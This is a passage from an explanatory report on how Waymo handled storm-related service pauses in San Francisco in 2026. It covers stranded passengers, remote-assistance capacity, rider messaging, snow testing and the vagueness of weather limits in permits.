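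Five days later, Waymo stopped in advance, announcing on Sunday, November 22, that it would pause Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists Waymo's reasons as forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air), exceptionally high "king" tides and public safety advisories. Mayor Daniel Lurie had discussed the forecast with the company for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

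By Monday, forecasters expected less rain and wind than Mayor Lurie had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. They expected the most persistent rain on Tuesday night and the highest tides on Tuesday and Wednesday. Waymo was closed on Monday, the day Lurie had advised residents to use for errands and holiday travel.

A pause beginning on Monday night might have served riders better. But the weaker forecast doesn't show that Waymo decided badly on Sunday, when it had less information and had stranded passengers four days before. High tides could also flood low streets without any rain. Tides are predictable, though, so Waymo could close specific waterfront roads on its map for a few hours around each peak and keep serving the rest of the city.

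### Getting people out of the cars

A citywide pause stops new rides, but the operator still has to decide what to do with cars already carrying passengers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how, during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Waymo said in CNA's *Waymo resumes San Francisco service after power outage pause* that most trips under way ended normally.

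Parking is more dangerous in a flood than in a power cut. Knudsen's car first got stuck because it pulled over in the wrong place. Before a storm, the operator should choose parking places on high ground and send cars there while the roads are still open.

Passengers also depend on staff who can help the car remotely. In the November storm, Amy Gutiérrez waited about half an hour at a flooded intersection before Waymo's staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. "We were trapped there", she said, according to Infobae. Frazer couldn't reach support and guessed that too many people were calling at once.

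That guess is plausible because bad weather affects many cars together. For example, 20 staff who each need five minutes per request can handle 240 requests an hour. If 500 cars each need help once every four hours, 125 requests arrive an hour and nobody waits long. If a storm raises the rate to one request per car per hour, 500 arrive, and after an hour 260 are waiting. A new request then waits about 65 minutes. With 250 cars out in the same storm, the queue would grow by only ten requests an hour.

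Reducing the fleet before a storm, as Waymo did, can therefore help passengers more than the number of lost rides suggests. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, also says delays can grow longer than a staff shortage alone would cause. During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, so staff had to free them in the right order.

Knudsen got a notification that roadside help would take an estimated 54 minutes. After she spoke to customer service, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. An operator could arrange such backup before a storm, although human drivers may be scarce during it and may face the same flooded streets.

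### What the app told riders

On November 18, people who opened the app read that Waymo had "paused for now due to weather". Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo promised in the message to return when road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear. In its message for the Christmas Day pause in 2025, Waymo gave a more specific reason, the National Weather Service's flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

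Both messages make clear whether a car will come. Naming the official warning is more useful than saying "weather", because riders can look it up and see when it is due to end. An estimated time for the next decision would also help, even if the company can't promise to resume service then.

Neither message helps someone about to get in while the service is still running. On the morning of the storm, a rider needed to know that the trip might take hours or end early. The company could calculate the chance of this from its own records and show a warning before the rider confirms: "Heavy rain. About 1 trip in 30 is ending early. Allow extra time." The figure here is invented, and a real one would have to come from trips in similar rain, not a yearly average.

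Even regular riders can't work this out for themselves. Frazer had taken about 500 Waymo rides, and this was by far the worst. After her ride, Knudsen told the newspaper that she wasn't sure she would take a Waymo again in bad weather. That is the right kind of lesson, because it leaves her free to use one on dry days.

Passengers inside a stopped car need to know why it has stopped, whether to stay inside and who is coming. Engadget describes a car that idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. That instruction is often good advice in traffic, but it could become dangerous if water is rising around the car, so a person should review it for each car.

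### Waymo's reasons and its critics

Waymo presents its pauses as evidence of caution. In May it described them as proactive decisions by a company that wants to be a good neighbour. In November it said the pauses were also meant to keep roads clear for emergency crews. It blamed the trouble in Atlanta on a storm that nobody had predicted.

Critics mainly complain that Waymo keeps learning about floods while operating on public streets. Engadget notes that a software recall in May was followed by more flooding in Atlanta and then stuck cars in San Francisco, and concludes that the problem may be harder than it looks. The timing supports the critics, because in San Antonio, in Atlanta and on November 18, the strongest restrictions came only after cars were in trouble. Some of these mistakes also affected other people, since a stalled taxi holds up drivers who never chose to rely on it.

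It would be unfair to expect no stuck cars, because people misjudge floods too. Barmann notes that San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater on the same morning. Pausing the service early may increase the total danger if riders who can't get a taxi drive themselves through the storm. To settle the argument, Waymo would have to publish how many trips it made in heavy rain and how many ended in floodwater, ideally with the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

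For now, the critics have the better case about November 18, when Waymo had a forecast and hours of reports from its own cars. Waymo has the better case about November 23, because a company that has just stranded passengers should lean towards stopping, at least until it can show that its cars recognise deep water.

### Snow, other operators and permits

Snow will be the next test for driverless fleets. Waymo reported in October 2025 that it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also tests on closed courses and in simulation, and says its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road. The company opened in Denver in September 2026, but in late November it was still testing there in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times. Denver riders who can get a car in autumn may therefore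 be unable to get one after a heavy snowfall.

Tens of thousands of miles in snow is enough to find common problems but not to establish safety. If a fleet drove 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, its true rate could still be as high as one crash in about 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. US drivers average roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles. Waymo therefore has to supplement its road miles with simulation and closed-course tests, and the accuracy of their results depends on how closely the tests match real snow.

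Other companies have also been cautious. May Mobility began running shuttles in snowy Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 2022 with a human operator on board. Tesla told its first taxi riders in Austin in 2025 that service might be limited or unavailable in bad weather, but did not tell them what counts as bad.

Permits have been nearly as vague. In 2020, California's DMV approved Nuro's delivery vehicles for fair weather only. In 2021, it allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, to operate in light rain and light fog, and Waymo to operate in rain and light fog. These limits show which companies were allowed to drive in worse weather, but "rain" covers everything from a drizzle to a storm that brings nearly a month's rain in a day.

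California's 2018 deployment rules required applicants to list common conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which their vehicles could not operate reliably. Such a list might not have covered the 2026 floods, because the problem was the depth of water at particular places. A limit in millimetres of rain per hour would be easier to check, but it would not cover flooding from a king tide on a dry day. Regulators could ask for a rainfall limit and a list of streets that the operator closes to its vehicles at high tide or in heavy rain.

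A second California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, deals with passengers. In its *Advice Letter Summary Cover Sheet* (2025), Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan because it was expanding its territory. Such a plan would be a good place to limit how long a passenger may wait for help in a stopped car and how many cars may be out in a storm for each person available to answer them.
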